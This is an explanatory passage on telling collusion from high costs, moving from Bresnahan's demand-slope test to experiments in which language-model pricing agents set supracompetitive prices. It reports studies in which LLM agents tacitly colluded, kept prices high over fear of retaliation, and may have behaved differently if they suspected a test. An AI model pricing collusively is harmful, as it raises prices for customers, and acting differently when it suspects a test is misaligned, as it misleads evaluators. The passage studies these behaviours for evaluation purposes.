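Economists who see a high price face a similar problem, because it may come from collusion or from high costs. Aguirregabiria credits the economist Timothy Bresnahan with pioneering research on inferring the form of competition from market data. In a 1982 article, Bresnahan argued that changes in the slope of demand can distinguish collusion from high costs even if outsiders don't know the firms' costs.

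Suppose two identical firms each sell *q* units, and each extra unit sold lowers the market price by *b*. A firm acting independently counts this loss only on its own *q* units. Colluding firms count it on all 2*q*. If a firm puts a weight *a* on its rival's profit, its best choice satisfies

price − *bq*(1 + *a*) = marginal cost.

The weight is zero for an independent firm and one for a firm that maximises joint profit. When *b* is 1, the formula gives a price of 2 + 2*q* both for two independent firms whose marginal cost is 2 + *q* and for two colluding firms whose marginal cost is always 2, so the two markets look the same.

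| Demand | Price with independent firms | Price with colluding firms |
|---|---|---|
| Price = 10 − total output | 6 | 6 |
| Price = 14 − total output | 8 | 8 |
| Price = 14 − 2 × total output | 7.14 | 8 |

Demand is higher in the second row than in the first but has the same slope, and both prices are higher by 2. In the third row, demand is steeper than in the first. Customers would still pay 6 for the original output of 4 units, but both pairs of firms now gain by selling less. The colluding firms gain more because they count the effect of the steeper slope on twice as many units, so they raise the price further.

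The test assumes that costs and the firms' way of competing stay the same when demand changes. It also assumes that firms correctly predict each other's output, which the fast-food studies described earlier give reason to doubt. The test does not explain why firms behave as they do. An estimate of *a* = 1 means that firms act as if each cared fully about the other's profit, but selfish firms that fear a price war may act the same way.

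### Two reasons not to undercut

Researchers who test language models in a simulated market set its costs and demand, so they can calculate the competitive price and the price that maximises joint profit, but they still have to work out why a model charges a high price.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a market with four firms. Each firm earns about 0.08 per period at the competitive price of 1.33 and 0.20 at the joint-profit price of 2.05. If one firm cuts its price from 2.05 to 1.50 while the others keep theirs at 2.05, its profit rises to 0.34 and each rival's falls to 0.08. The firm gains 0.14 and its rivals together lose 0.36, so a firm that puts a weight of more than about 0.4 on their profits will not undercut them. A selfish firm will also keep its price at 2.05 if it expects the others to respond to a cut with competitive prices for two periods, because it would then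 lose 0.24, which is more than the 0.14 it gained.

These two firms charge the same price, one because of its preferences and the other because of its beliefs. A language model may also charge a high price because its instructions steer it toward one, without weighing either.

### Changing the instructions

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. The agents saw each other's past prices but could not communicate, and their instructions did not mention collusion. There were two versions of the instructions, both with long-run profit as the goal. One added that the agent should not undermine profitability, while the other encouraged risky experiments and stated that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales.

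Both versions of the instructions led to prices above the competitive level, but the profit-focused one led to much higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. The model and the market were the same, so the wording caused the difference. Part of the effect came from the opponent's instructions. When Fish and colleagues paired the two versions, the agent with profit-focused instructions charged more than its competitor, but less than it charged against an agent with the same instructions.

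The wording of instructions also affected profits in auctions where the highest bidder won and paid its bid. Bidders earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value when their instructions emphasised that lower bids mean higher profits, but 0.6% when the instructions emphasised that higher bids win more often.

To test whether fear of a price war raised prices, Fish and colleagues returned to early periods of finished games and replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Prices rose by 0.039, about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by a similar amount. The plans therefore affected prices, but the new sentences contained instructions as well as concerns. One began, "Try to avoid drastic drops in our price." An agent that follows its own notes would respond to this instruction even if it didn't expect retaliation. A plain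 prediction, such as "the competitor matches every price cut", would better test whether expecting retaliation affects the agent's prices.

The agents retaliated only mildly. With the profit-focused instructions, when a competitor cut its price by 10 cents, an agent lowered its own by about 1 cent on average in the next period. With the other instructions, it lowered its price by about a fifth of a cent. If these agents kept prices high because they expected severe punishment, they probably overestimated it, although a very large cut might have provoked a stronger response.

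An agent that values early profits more should worry less about future retaliation. But when Fish and colleagues changed the second version of the instructions to say that sooner profits are always preferable, the average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often. This is some evidence that the agents were not carefully calculating the costs of retaliation. The evidence is not strong, because the instructions did not say how much more early profits were worth.

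None of these treatments tests for a preference for joint profit, but disclosing the competitor's policy to the agent could. The price that maximizes joint profit in this market is about 1.92, and experimenters could tell the agent in the prompt that its competitor will charge 1.92 in every period, whatever the agent does. Once it had learned how demand worked, a selfish agent would charge about 1.66, while an agent that cared equally about both firms' profits would charge 1.92.

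Newer models can also set high prices. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit-focused instructions. The model charged 1.79 on average, compared with a competitive price of 1.47.

### Hiding the competitor's prices

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) began with a setup like Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer's and changed one feature at a time. Prices stayed high when the agents had to give probabilities for a range of prices instead of choosing one. Prices fell most when the agents saw a summary instead of the full market history, and when they could not see the competitor's price and so could hardly respond to a cut in it.

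The agents' written plans also changed, with 96–99% discussing the competitor's behaviour when agents had full histories and could see the competitor's prices, compared with 3–6% when they had only summaries and could not see those prices. In markets with high prices, agents often wrote that undercutting would lead the competitor to charge less in future.

Expecting retaliation explains these results better than a fixed preference for joint profit does, since an agent that wanted both firms to do well could charge a high price without seeing its competitor's. But hiding prices also makes it harder to learn which prices are profitable. Bichler and colleagues ran each treatment only five times, and single runs varied widely, so the size of each effect is uncertain.

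Another of their experiments provides stronger evidence against a general preference for joint profit. Agents that saw only summaries of their own results competed in a market where the cheaper seller wins every customer. Against four conventional learning algorithms, these agents took 71–72% of total profits, mainly by undercutting. An agent trying to maximise joint profit would have kept its price up.

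### Changing the competitors

Lee gave every agent the same instructions and varied which models were in the market. The models were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a small DeepSeek model, all with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. Each combination of models played 20 games of 200 periods. The price and the share of the gain from collusion in the table below come from the last 50 periods of markets where all four firms used the same model. A share of 0% means competitive profits and 100% means the highest possible joint profit.

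| Model | Average opening price | Later price | Share of the gain from collusion | Cuts its price after a rival undercuts it (after period 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 3.00 | 2.29 | 72% | 22% |
| Claude | 2.50 | 1.91 | 79% | 18% |
| DeepSeek | 2.74 | 1.51 | 24% | 31% |
| GPT | 1.87 | 2.62 | −15% | 30% |

All the models received the same wording, so it cannot explain the differences between them. A preference for joint profit cannot explain the highest prices, because those prices hurt the firms as well as their customers. GPT markets usually drifted well above the joint-profit price of 2.05. Four of the 20 Gemini markets stayed at 3.00, where each firm earned less than half its competitive profit, yet the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

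Retaliation became less common as the game went on. During the first 30 periods, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek cut their prices after more than half of new undercuts, so a firm could reasonably have learned to expect a price war. Later, they left most undercuts unanswered, and a firm that still kept its price high to avoid a price war was relying on an outdated belief. Such a firm may also have stopped reconsidering its price, since a third of Gemini firms and two fifths of Claude firms never changed theirs after period 30.

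DeepSeek firms benefited from this inertia. In markets with two DeepSeek and two Gemini firms, DeepSeek charged about six cents less and earned more. Its firms captured 87% of the gain from collusion, compared with 24% when they faced only copies of themselves. An evaluator who used this percentage to measure willingness to collude would get very different answers depending on DeepSeek's competitors.

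### High prices without collusion

Treating a high price as a sign of collusion assumes that models would otherwise reach the competitive price. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption in a double auction, where buyers and sellers post offers and trade when their prices meet. The auction had 11 buyers and 11 sellers, each with a private limit on the price it could profitably accept. The competitive outcome was six trades per round at $2.00. In the 1962 experiment that the study copied, human traders were within three cents of that price by the third of five rounds.

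The models did not fully converge. GPT-5.4 mini came closest. Its average price fell from $2.33 to $2.13 over five rounds, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's price was $2.24 in the last round. GPT-5.4 completed only two to four trades per round on average, because its agents kept improving their offers by one cent until time ran out. Buyers and sellers both missed profitable trades this way, so they were probably not coordinating for their joint benefit.

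Struski and colleagues warn against treating prices above the competitive level as proof of collusion. They varied only the model, so their study has no treatment that separates concern for joint profit from fear of retaliation or from the effect of the instructions. Slow convergence in a double auction also doesn't prove that two sellers in a simpler market would fail to converge.

Opening offers in these auctions were also an unreliable sign of generosity. Once one side of the market had made an offer, GPT-5.4 agents on the other side almost always opened at their own limit, conceding all their potential profit. Yet the same model usually haggled over single cents. Struski and colleagues attribute the concession to anchoring on the first offer.

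*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) instead attributes high prices to intentional tacit collusion. It studies markets in which five GPT-4 firms decide how much to produce. The four largest, which had 95% of the market, produced less than in equilibrium and so raised the price, while the smallest produced more. The paper argues that this was intentional, because the models could have reached the competitive outcome.

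Even if the models could compete, the large firms could have been protecting joint profit or avoiding retaliation. The small firm's behaviour fits self-interest, because a firm in this kind of market usually gains by producing more when its rivals produce less. The same model may therefore look collusive when it runs a large firm and competitive when it runs a small one.

### What large observational datasets add

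Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI pricing tools. Records from real markets would show agents facing a much wider range of opponents than most experiments do, which would help an evaluator find behaviour that appears only against unusual opponents. With real money at stake, an agent would also have less reason to suspect a test or to treat the other party's losses as fictional. The GLEE games offer this variety of opponents, but their stakes are positions on a leaderboard.

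Lee cites a study of older pricing software at German petrol stations. Profit margins rose after both stations in a local market adopted the software, but not when only one did. This suggests that the effect depended on the competitor, but it does not show whether the software had learned to punish price cuts or had simply stopped making them.

Observational records usually omit what each agent believed. The evaluator may not know the payoffs either, since a company's true costs and its instructions to the agent are often private. Opponents also change over time, and agents may choose whom they deal with. An agent that mostly meets generous partners may appear more cooperative than an identical agent that meets aggressive ones.

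If an agent makes larger concessions in September than in August, it may have become more generous, it may have met tougher opponents, or its owner may have changed a rule in its software. Millions more offers from the same two months could leave all three explanations open.

A platform could collect more useful data by assigning private valuations and opponents at random. GLEE's negotiation game already gives the two sides private valuations. Random assignment would produce private changes in payoffs like those that separated beliefs from preferences in the joint project. The platform could also ask agents how likely the other side is to accept and check their answers against their offers, as Yamin and colleagues did with diagnoses.
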